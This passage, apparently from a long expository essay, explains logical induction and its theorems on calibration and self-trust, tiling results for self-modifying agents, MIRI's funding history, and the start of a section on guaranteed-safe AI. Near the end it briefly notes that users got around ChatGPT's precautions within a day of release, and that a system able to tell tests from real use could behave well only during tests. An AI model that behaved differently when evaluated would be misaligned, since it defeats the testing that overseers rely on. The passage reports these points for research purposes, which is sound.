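- If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

The first two conditions hold because a trader could otherwise keep buying a proved sentence for less than a dollar, or keep selling a refuted one for more than nothing. For the third condition, suppose φ and ψ settle at 30 cents each and "φ or ψ" settles at 70. Once the deductive process has ruled out both being true, a trader can buy a share of φ and a share of ψ for 60 cents and sell a share of "φ or ψ" for 70. The holdings cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader gains 10 cents and can repeat the trade the next day.

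The limit's third property is non-dogmatism. If T does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0, and if T does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1. This holds because the trader described earlier, which spends at most 50 cents on one share, at most 25 on the next, and so on, would exploit the market if the price of φ sank to zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the price. There is a positive constant C such that P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ) for every φ that T does not refute, where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. They do not give a value for C. Apart from C, the bound is like the minimum in the later version of Demski's prior.

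Demski's 2012 prior already had versions of all these properties. Like that prior, logical inductors avoid Sawin and Demski's impossibility theorem because they never become certain of a true generalisation that T cannot prove.

Checking more and more numbers would not help settle such sentences. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives a simple example. "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true of any finite range, such as the numbers up to a million. A bookmaker who paid out according to finite checks would therefore pay the wrong side, no matter how many numbers were checked.

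### Getting ahead of the proofs

Good behaviour in the limit is easy to achieve, since a reasoner that only waits for proofs also becomes certain of every theorem eventually. The more interesting results about logical inductors concern sentences that will not be proved for a long time.

Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2. T cannot prove this in general, but it can prove it for each particular input by running the program. If the run on input *n* takes 2ⁿ days, the deductive process confirms the *n*th statement, that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*, only after that long, which is about a billion days for the 30th. But the statements are easy to write down, so by a theorem called *provability induction*, a logical inductor gives the *n*th statement a price close to a dollar by day *n*, for all large enough *n*. In general, if a polynomial-time program lists theorems φ₁,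 φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

The trader for this theorem waits for a day *n* on which φₙ costs less than 90 cents and buys one share. It holds the share until φₙ is proved, then waits for another such day. It never risks more than 90 cents and makes at least 10 cents each time. If there were infinitely many such days, it would exploit the market, however long it had to wait between profits.

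Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably believe the next one before checking it. The pace of one sentence a day is arbitrary. A fast program can also list φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on, so the price of sentence number *n*² on day *n* approaches a dollar too. Another theorem shows that once the inductor has learned a pattern of this kind, its prices stay accurate.

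Many lists mix true and false sentences in no discernible order. For example, let φₙ be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the positions grow so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. About a tenth of the claims should be true. If no efficient method can pick out a part of the list where 7s are unusually common or rare, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.1. Efficient methods here include even those that use the market's own prices. The price of each claim later moves to 0 or 1, once the deductive process has computed the digit.

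If the price were below 9 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying shares at those prices. By assumption, its purchases would not be an unusually unlucky selection, so about one in ten would pay a dollar and the trader would gain at least a cent per share on average. It would limit its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share in total.

The 10% figure depends on an unproven assumption. Yuan points out that mathematicians don't even know whether every digit appears equally often in π in the long run. If 7s turned out to be rarer among the chosen digits, the price would have to follow their true frequency.

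Logical inductors also respect relations between lists of sentences, including all those that inductive coherence requires. For example, if T proves for every *n* that exactly three of seven sentences are true, the total of the seven prices on day *n* approaches three dollars as *n* grows, even when nothing indicates which three are true.

### What calibration means here

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the things to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. For logical inductors the exact claim is weaker. Take a list of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out and that T can each prove or refute. Suppose that on infinitely many days *n* the price Pₙ(φₙ) lies between *a* and *b*. Consider the fraction of true sentences among those priced in this range:

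- If the fraction settles towards a limit as the list grows, the limit lies between *a* and *b*.
- If the fraction never settles, it still returns again and again to the range from *a* to *b*, or arbitrarily close to it.

(The formal version gives less weight to prices near the edges of the range, which keeps the trader's strategy continuous.)

Calibration alone does not show much. A forecaster can improve the record of its 80% predictions by including a few things it is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger property, which they call unbiasedness. Write tᵢ for 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, and choose weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to infinity. The weights can depend on the prices, so they can single out any part of the list that an efficient trader could single out. The average error over the first *n* sentences is

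Bₙ = (sum of wᵢ × (Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ)) / (sum of wᵢ).

The theorem is that 0 is a *limit point* of Bₙ, meaning that for any positive margin, Bₙ comes within that margin of 0 infinitely often. If Bₙ converges, it converges to 0. But it need not converge, and it can be large between the times it is close to 0.

One example in the paper shows how large the average error can be. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. As with the coin tosses in the earlier work on delayed results, a single unpredictable fact settles each block, in this case whether a very distant digit of π is even. The right price is again 50 cents throughout. At the end of any block after the first, that block makes up about 90% of all sentences so far. If its sentences were true, the average error is at most 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and if they were false, it is at least +0.4. The average error therefore swings back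 and forth forever, passing 0 each time it changes sign. The reasoner is doing as well as it can, but anyone who inspected its record at the end of a block would think it badly biased.

The average error converges to 0 if feedback arrives in time, meaning that the weights select sentences sparsely enough for a fast program to work out each answer before the next selected sentence is due. The scoring method of Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor also uses a sparse set of sentences.

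If the answers to a set of sentences always arrive late, a logical inductor's average error on those sentences can be large at almost every point in time. Answers might well arrive late in safety applications, because people want a forecast when they cannot wait to see what a system does.

### Nothing follows about a particular day

The criterion requires little of a market's prices at any fixed time. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor would still be one if it priced every sentence at 0 on day 23, including both "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation.

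The proof converts a trader that exploits one of the markets into a trader that exploits the other. The same trader won't always work in both, because its later orders might depend on the prices that changed. The new trader therefore has the original prices for the altered days written into its program, so it places the same orders as before. Its total winnings change by at most a fixed amount, so they remain unlimited.

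The argument also works for the first billion days, so the criterion allows any price from 0 to 1 for a given sentence on a given day.

The 2016 algorithm does not spoil its own prices in this way, but its early prices are little more trustworthy. On any day, it gives a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences, because no trader has mentioned the others yet. If the price of "this program will fail" is 0 on day 50, that may be because no trader has mentioned the sentence.

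Conditional probabilities can go wrong too. In the comments on Yuan's post, Corfield described someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend then points out that the formula gives the right area for a flat ring when the height is zero. If there was a 10% chance that the formula would be wrong and still pass this test, its total chance of passing was 60%, so confidence in it should rise to 50/60, or about 83%.

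A logical inductor can make the same calculation by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ. But it may not yet have learned that "φ and ψ" cannot be more probable than ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the first price is 12 cents and the second is 1 cent on day 17, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. They therefore cap conditional probabilities at 100%, and prove that a logical inductor conditioned on ψ in this way is itself a logical inductor for the theory T plus ψ. It has all the same long-run properties, but these don't guarantee that the capped probability on day 17 is accurate.

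### No computable deadline

It would help to know when the bad period ends. One might hope for a rule that takes a sentence and a margin and names a day after which the price, if the sentence is provable, stays within that margin of a dollar. No computer program can implement such a rule for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations. Suppose there were a program *f* that did so, where *f*(φ, ε) is the day for sentence φ and margin ε. It could be used to decide whether T proves any given sentence φ:

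1. Run two searches side by side. The first goes through all proofs in T, looking for a proof of φ.
2. The second calculates prices and tries smaller and smaller margins. It looks for a margin ε and a day later than *f*(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.
3. If T proves φ, the first search finds a proof eventually. The second never succeeds, because *f* is supposed to rule out such days.
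4. If T does not prove φ, the first search never succeeds. By non-dogmatism, however, the price of φ settles below a dollar. For a small enough margin it eventually stays below 1 − ε, so the second search finds a suitable day.
5. One search always succeeds, and it shows whether T proves φ. But no program can decide this for every sentence, so *f* cannot exist.

Deadlines may still exist for special kinds of sentence. The result applies to any method with the same limiting behaviour, including Demski's prior, because the proof assumes only that prices are computable, that the prices of theorems approach a dollar, and that the prices of all other sentences stay below a dollar in the limit. The algorithm's slowness is therefore only part of the problem, since a faster one could not provide a general deadline either.

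The 2016 construction limits the total amount that any one trader can win. The trading firm gains less than $1 in all, and its other members together lose at most $2, so trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the trader that looks for underpriced theorems were third on the list with a budget of $1, which is enough for it. It could win at most $48, so if it made at least 10 cents on each bargain, it could profit from at most 480 of them.

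Useful traders will be much further down the list than third. If the list takes shorter programs first, a trader that needs a 100-bit program could be number 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the limit on its winnings would be a number with more than 10²⁹ digits. Weights that fall more slowly down the list would reduce this limit, perhaps to around 10³⁰ dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for clarity, not speed. But even a small limit on the number of profitable mistakes doesn't restrict when they happen, so the 480th could come on day 500 or day 10⁵⁰⁰.

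### A credence and a bound

Suppose a program makes random choices as it runs, so that it has a definite probability *q* of failing. The program's code determines *q*, but nobody can calculate its value. A sound bound of 0.1% guarantees that *q* is at most 0.001, provided the description of the program and its random choices is right.

A logical inductor can estimate *q*. Its estimate on day *n* is the average of the prices of "*q* > 0", "*q* > 1/*n*", "*q* > 2/*n*" and so on up to "*q* > (*n* − 1)/*n*". If on day 1,000 the first sentence costs a dollar and the others cost nothing, the estimate is 0.1%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these estimates converge and that they eventually behave like ordinary averages. But the estimate on day 1,000 could be 0.1% even if *q* is really 0.5, because none of their theorems limits the error on that day.

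One could also ask for the price of the sentence "*q* is at most 0.001". A price of 99.9 cents expresses high confidence in the bound without guaranteeing it. If the deductive process has released a proof of the sentence, the bound is sound because of the proof, and the high price is a result of it.

The number 0.1% therefore means something different in each case. As a logical inductor's credence, it comes from a method that is well calibrated in the long run, in the qualified sense above. Someone who uses it to make an endless series of small decisions can expect the method's exploitable mistakes to stop mattering eventually. But the theorems give no assurance to someone who must decide once whether to run a dangerous program, because the criterion permits any finite loss and that decision may fall within the period of losses.

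A bound is also easier to check than a price, because it comes with an argument that someone else can inspect. The logical induction algorithm sets prices by searching for numbers at which a mixture of traders makes almost no money. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the inventors of logical induction concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

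Still, a bound is not better for every purpose. An upper bound of 100% on a probability is always sound, but for many programs nobody may be able to prove a much stronger one. A credence is useful because it can be informative long before a proof is available.

### What the theory is for

Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction to describe good reasoning about unproved statements, not as a safety tool, so it would be unfair to fault it for all this. They write that "logical inductors are not intended for practical use" and call the running time "abysmal". They compare their theory with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out, but whose basic idea of combining many predictors is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that their method of combining small pieces of logical knowledge will be useful in the same way.

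Garrabrant and colleagues also have a safety argument for the theory. Practical systems that reason about programs, or about their own beliefs, will use heuristics and approximations. Garrabrant and colleagues believe designers will find it easier to make such systems reliable if they can relate the approximations to an ideal method known to work in principle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which surveys the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes logical induction as an "early attempt" to extend Solomonoff's approach to mathematical uncertainty.

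The comparison with Solomonoff is fair in the limit. If the language is extended with a sequence of new sentences that T does not constrain, such as readings from an instrument, the limiting prices predict them at least as well as Solomonoff's method, up to a constant factor. The comparison is less fair at finite times. If a 100-bit program predicts a sequence well, Solomonoff's method does at most about 100 bits worse over the whole sequence, on the standard logarithmic measure of error. That bound is small and definite, although the predictions cannot be computed. The 2016 algorithm is computable, but its corresponding bound is the astronomical one above, which is too large to be useful.

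*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, identifies similar gaps in the theory. It credits logical inductors with converging towards the laws of probability and with not treating the results of fixed computations as if they were random. But it notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper limits on what a reasoner with a given amount could do. So someone could not use the theory to find out whether a system had thought long enough about a question, or whether its hardware was too limited to answer it.

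Someone who needs a probability for a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, also cannot tell the 2016 algorithm to concentrate on related sentences. Corfield objected that logical induction leaves out one of the most interesting parts of mathematical judgement, the reasons that lead a mathematician to believe a particular conjecture. Yuan replied that how people actually reason is mostly a matter for cognitive science, while logical induction addresses how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. Once both questions have answers, one can compare them. Yuan was enthusiastic about the theory and hoped mathematicians would pay it more attention.

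Yuan's distinction answers Corfield's complaint about psychology, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about direction. An ideal reasoner with limited time should spend it on the questions that matter, so a theory that leaves out how to choose those questions is incomplete even as a theory of ideal reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this and list the gap among their open problems.

### Cheaper versions

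In 2016 they also suggested an experiment that would cover a narrow subject, use only very fast traders, and look for roughly stable prices with standard approximation methods such as gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps. They left open the empirical question of whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns. Even if it worked well, the theorems about logical inductors would not automatically apply to it, so the evidence for it would be the same kind people have for any statistical model.

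*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) presents a related theory that needs less computation and covers choices as well as beliefs. It replaces traders with hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A hypothesis loses wealth when it promises more than the agent then receives. It also gets a small daily allowance, so that it can be tried again later if it starts badly. For example, hypothesis number *i* might receive 1/(*n* × *i*²) on day *n* if *i* is less than *n*, and nothing otherwise. On day 100, hypothesis 3 would then receive 1/900, and hypotheses numbered 100 or higher would receive nothing.

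The agent can ignore any hypothesis that has never received an allowance, because such a hypothesis cannot influence a decision. On any day, the agent therefore has to run only finitely many hypotheses and compare their promises. If new hypotheses join slowly enough, the agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do, and the extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes, provided a fast program can compute it. This takes far less computing time than a market maker that tries one list of prices after another until it finds one that works.

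Adding hypotheses more slowly reduces each day's computation but delays some that might be needed. The theory also relies on rewards that actually arrive. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* observes that examples in this literature involve only logical questions that a finite computation can settle, since a game has to pay out at some point. Logical inductors can assign probabilities to sentences even when bets on them never pay out, and part of their extra computation goes to tracking what is still plausible. Reducing each day's computation is worthwhile for any practical use, but it does not determine how many days are enough.

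## Whether an agent with such beliefs can trust its successors

In the 2013 work, the parent agent could not approve its successor because it could not accept in advance that whatever the successor proved would be true. A logical inductor can learn that a source of claims is reliable without a proof, as it learns any other pattern, by assigning probabilities to the claims before anyone has checked them. Garrabrant and colleagues proved theorems about how far this trust extends to formal theories and to the inductor's own later probabilities. But an agent also has to act, and most of the later work on trust has been about decisions.

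### Trust in proofs of any given length

Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, but it can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 has a million symbols or fewer, because there are only finitely many texts of that length and a computer could check them all. More generally, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, it proves for each *n* that no proof of 0 = 1 has *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer. These claims are also easy to write down, so by provability induction a logical inductor gives the *n*th claim a price close to a dollar by day *n*, for all large enough *n*, even if checking the claim would take longer than the age of the universe.

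The inductor can also come to trust theories stronger than its own. An inductor given only theorems of Peano arithmetic will learn that the usual axioms of set theory, which prove Peano arithmetic consistent, yield no contradiction in *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer (assuming they are consistent). Garrabrant and colleagues call these results unimpressive on their own, since a reasoner could do equally well by presuming every theory consistent until somebody found a contradiction. So they also proved that if a fast program lists inconsistent theories, the price on day *n* of "the *n*th theory is inconsistent" approaches a dollar as *n* grows, even when the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

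This provides most of what the parent agent lacked. For any fixed length, a theory T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most that length, then φ". Either such a proof exists, and then T proves φ, or a search through all texts up to that length shows that there is none. But proving the statement this way requires the search, which the parent hoped to avoid by building a successor. The inductor can assign these statements a high probability before anyone has searched.

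The price of the unlimited claim "Peano arithmetic is consistent" settles strictly between 0 and 1, by non-dogmatism, because the theory neither proves nor refutes it. The inductor assigns some probability to a contradiction whose length is a nonstandard number. Similarly, if a program runs forever but the theory cannot prove this, the price of "it stops eventually" stays above 0, while the price of "it stops within *f*(*n*) steps" goes to 0.

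### Trust in its own later prices

The 2013 principle required a reasoner to be certain of its own probabilities to within any positive margin. A logical inductor approaches this certainty over time. Suppose fast programs supply, for each day *n*, a sentence φₙ and two numbers *a* and *b*. If today's price of φₙ lies between *a* and *b* and is not too close to either, the inductor gives a price near $1 to the sentence "today's price of φₙ is between *a* and *b*". If today's price is clearly outside the range, it gives that sentence a price near $0. The excluded zone around *a* and *b* and the remaining error both shrink to zero as *n* grows. Like the other theorems, this one guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day.

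A logical inductor's beliefs about its later prices bear on whether it can trust them. If a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow's evidence will make her 90% sure Miss Scarlet is guilty, and a 50% chance that it will leave her 20% sure, then by the laws of probability she should be 55% sure today. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors come to satisfy the same relation when their prices change through further thought. Once an inductor has learned how its prices work, it will not price a sentence at 30 cents while expecting the price to be 80 cents next week.

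Their self-trust theorem goes further. It concerns the probability that the inductor gives φ today on the condition that its own price for φ on some later day is above *p*. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that goes to 0". Suppose the price of "my later price for φ is above 95 cents" is 40 cents. Then the price of "φ is true and my later price for it is above 95 cents" should be at least 95% of that, or 38 cents. If it is only 30, a trader can do the following:

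1. Today, buy one share of the combined sentence for 30 cents and sell 0.95 shares of the sentence about the later price, for 38 cents. This leaves the trader 8 cents ahead.
2. If the later price is above 95 cents, the trader owes 95 cents on the shares it sold. It covers the debt by selling one share of φ, and the combined sentence it holds is now worth exactly as much as that share of φ.
3. If the later price is 95 cents or less, both sentences from step 1 are worthless and the trader owes nothing.

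The trader keeps at least 8 cents in both cases, so an inductor cannot leave such gaps open forever.

The exact theorem differs from the rough version at the threshold. Let φ be the sentence "my later price for φ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the right conditional probability is 0, but the rough version would require at least 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by giving later prices just above *p* a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1. Given that its later price for this φ will be exactly 50 cents, an inductor considers φ almost certainly false, but given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it assigns φ a probability of about 50%. It can therefore trust its later self in general and still identify a question that its later self will get wrong.

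### How this differs from the trust that Löb's theorem forbids

Let φ be the false claim that wiping the successor's memory leads to the goal. If an agent that reasons by proof trusts in advance that any proof of φ would be correct, then by Löb's theorem it can prove φ, and so it concludes that it should wipe the memory.

A logical inductor can trust its later judgement about φ while giving φ a probability of only 1%. By the self-trust theorem, it gives φ a probability of about 95% or more on the condition that its later probability for φ is above 95%. But the conjunction of φ and this condition can't be more probable than φ, so once the inductor has learned this, it gives the condition a probability of at most about 1.05%. In this case, trusting its later judgement just means being nearly sure that it won't become convinced of something false.

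The steps of Löb's proof fail too. With prices in place of proofs, the proof would use a sentence ψ equivalent to "if the later price of ψ is above 95 cents, then φ". Since φ is false, ψ is true exactly when its later price is at most 95 cents. The price of such a self-referential sentence hovers at the threshold, here 95 cents, so the argument never establishes φ.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes a different approach that stays within logic. It identifies three assumptions about belief that produce Löb's theorem once self-referential sentences are available: an agent believes whatever it believes to follow from its beliefs, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes every theorem. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief include all three, and the paper proposes two replacements that avoid the obstacle. These make self-referential belief consistent, but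 a parent agent in doubt about a long computation would still need probabilities.

### Why trust in beliefs does not settle what to do

The self-trust theorem covers an inductor's later prices, which come from the same algorithm and the same deductive process. It does not cover a successor with a different design, or a successor's goals. A parent that wants to protect a file might be sure that its successor will correctly predict the effect of every command, yet the successor might use those predictions to delete the file.

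Garrabrant and colleagues list as a drawback of their algorithm that it makes no decisions, not even about what to think about. One could add a rule that chooses the action with the highest expected value according to the inductor's prices. But the agent must then assign prices to the consequences of actions it will not take.

*Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's survey of open problems, uses an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to illustrate the problem, but does not offer a decision rule that solves it. The agent knows its own code, looks for a proof of what it would get in each case, and takes the option that the proof shows is better. Let φ be the claim "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0".

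1. Suppose φ has a proof and the agent finds it before any other. Then it takes the $5 and gets 5.
2. This makes φ true. Its first half is plainly correct, and its second half is correct because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false.
3. The agent's theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if φ has a proof, then φ". By Löb's theorem it proves φ.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical mistake, since it never takes the $10 and φ never turns out false.

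Using probabilities does not remove the problem. If an agent is nearly certain that it will take the $5, then to evaluate taking the $10 it has to divide by the tiny probability of doing so, as with the 2013 probabilities, and the result can be almost anything. In his February 2026 essay *Coherent Care*, Demski considers giving the agent a "trembling hand", so that it takes every available action with at least some small probability. He thinks this is a good option because it resembles learning from experience. It is less attractive when the agent can rewrite itself. An agent that acts at random once in 1,000 decisions will make about 1,000 random decisions in a million, whereas Yudkowsky argued for a failure rate nearer to one in 10⁸.

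### Learning which advice to follow

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Demski, who was then at MIRI, deals with the two bills by making the agent test what it believes. The agent faces an endless series of choices and receives a reward after each one. It also keeps its own estimate of how much it will get, which it can compare with what the hypotheses promise. An agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

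- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again. It may go on ignoring the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent meets the two bills every day and has settled on the $5 because it believes the $10 is worth nothing. A hypothesis that taking the $10 yields 10 predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate every day, so the agent has to test it and will find that the prediction is correct. The agent can then no longer keep its estimate at 5, and with an estimate near 10 it has to take the $10 nearly always.

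Oesterheld and his co-authors also proved a "folk theorem" about what happens when several such agents play a game repeatedly. Folk theorems generally show that almost any outcome can be stable if it gives each player more than they could secure alone. In any single round of a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Two agents who play it repeatedly might still settle into either cooperation or betrayal, and both would be rational by this standard. So the theory explains how an agent can learn to rely on another, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will.

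This approach's main limitation for self-modification is that agents learn from repeated tests. An agent can try the $10 bill on Tuesday and go back to the $5 on Wednesday, but after a permanent rewrite, the original agent no longer exists to reverse the choice. Demski and colleagues similarly conclude in *Understanding Trust* that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences at any finite time.

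### Tiling theorems since 2016

*Understanding Trust* defines trust in terms of preferences instead of proofs. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A design tiles if an agent with that design trusts itself at later moments.

Ordinary decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. An agent that pays when asked gains 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its current situation refuses. Before the toss, that agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

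Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays without any rewriting. Demski and colleagues prove three results about such agents.

The simplest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, including its response to every possible situation. If its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks, any policy that includes self-modification has an equivalent one without it, so the agent has no reason to prefer the modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already worked out every later response is not trusting anyone, while Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had required trust in a successor whose actions the parent cannot predict.

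The alternative is an agent that chooses each response separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red. A second theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged individually. But this comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good.

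The third theorem makes the agent reason about how it will decide. It has five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to only one other situation and cannot cause further self-modifications.
- Modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly while being sure to give the new response anyway.
- The agent knows that its later choice will follow the same decision rule, though it need not know which action the rule will pick.
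- The agent is certain that the action it later picks on its own will also be the best one in combination with its best action now.
- It values "I will later do whatever is best in combination" at least as highly as the best specific pair of actions it can name.

At best, a self-modification forces the later self to choose the best response. By the last assumption, letting the later self choose that response on its own is worth at least as much, and by the third and fourth assumptions, it will do so. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

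Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, so the assumption almost violates the requirement that the parent not have to predict its successor. The agent must also hold expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 probabilities could support these but are uncomputable.

The theorem rules out a strict preference for self-modification, but an indifferent agent might still modify itself. The model also assumes that modifications are certain to work as intended, so the theorem does not address Yudkowsky's 2006 worry about rewrites that accidentally damage an agent's goals.

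### Fitting logical induction into the theorems

*Understanding Trust* explains why logical induction, an otherwise obvious source of realistic beliefs, is not yet suitable for such an agent. An updateless agent relies on the beliefs it had before it learned anything, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary. In *Coherent Care*, Demski calls the need to supply these initial beliefs a real drawback of updateless decision theory and asks which mathematical truths they should already include.

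Another problem is that a logical inductor has no prices for the situations it needs to compare. When an agent's beliefs change through thinking, its situation includes all its current beliefs, so a policy has to assign an action to every possible list of prices. But on any day an inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all those prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat proposed a variant with extra rules for very long sentences, under which the inductor's price changes again look like ordinary updates on evidence. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier specified an updateless theory for logical inductors, but *Understanding Trust* describes it as not very good, and it did not produce a tiling theorem. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that some further consistency rules would be enough.

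*Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's late 2024 call for people to join the project, mentions "a limited tiling result" for decisions based on logical induction. It credits the result to "Sam", presumably Eisenstat, but does not give its assumptions. Not everyone expects a general theorem to exist. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* wrote that updateless agents probably do not always want to remain as they are.

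A later online note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, combines Eisenstat's variant with the theory of bounded inductive rationality and claims to prove more. If the agent's valuation of its own later choice falls short of the chess-like assumption by ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. The note argues that, with enough feedback on rewards, the average of these errors over time goes to 0. The argument still needs either a further assumption about how the agent's responses in different situations relate to one another, or a requirement that the agent explore.

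Other researchers would need to check the proofs, but even if they are correct, a guarantee about average error is weak here. An agent that badly overvalues a rewrite on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making the mistake, even though its average error goes to 0. If the rewrite is permanent, one such mistake is enough to do lasting harm.

### Reviews, grants and MIRI's change of direction

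The anonymous reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016 covered other MIRI papers, so they are not evidence about logical induction. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite "strong reservations" about its research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, a summary of that decision, reports a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

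A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The decision was largely due to a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

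Open Philanthropy did not treat this one reviewer's opinion as decisive about the research, and its advisers' views on balance still left it sceptical. But it judged that the case for MIRI's research having "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become more robust. It later added $2,652,500 over two years and described the pros and cons as basically unchanged.

By then MIRI's priorities were shifting. In November 2018 Soares announced that it was pursuing new lines of research alongside its work on the theory of agents, and that it would keep most results private by default, partly because they might also help people build dangerous systems. In late 2020 MIRI reported that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the new lines to keep them as its main effort. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment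 research very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. These reasons concern the time available and the prospects of technical work in general, rather than any flaw in logical induction.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He suggested that people expected advanced AI to arrive before such theoretical work could be useful. He had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough, and that proving safety properties of a whole system was a better aim than proving a safety condition for every action. He also conceded that researchers might completely solve the problem of an AI trusting its own successors without learning much about when people should trust an AI. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), four people joined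 his project in spring 2025, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors.

Demski has since moved to the organisation AFFINE and now works on that harder question. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents an AI's progress, and the project aims to find out when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem does not answer this, because it relates an inductor only to its own later prices. Two inductors for the same theory agree in the limit about everything the theory proves or refutes, but one may converge much more slowly than the other, and they can disagree permanently about sentences the theory leaves undecided.

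## What a probability bound in guaranteed-safe AI is made of

Demski's project with two logical inductors is about when one reasoner should trust another that may have reasoned further. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals that aim to avoid relying on such trust. Before anyone switched on a powerful system, a separate procedure would have to establish, with an argument outsiders could check, that the system is unlikely to do harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its seventeen co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

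They want more than testing can provide. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months before release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, they write, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about three per million miles.) That conclusion also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars. A system that can tell tests from real use could also behave well only during tests.

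### World model, safety specification and verifier

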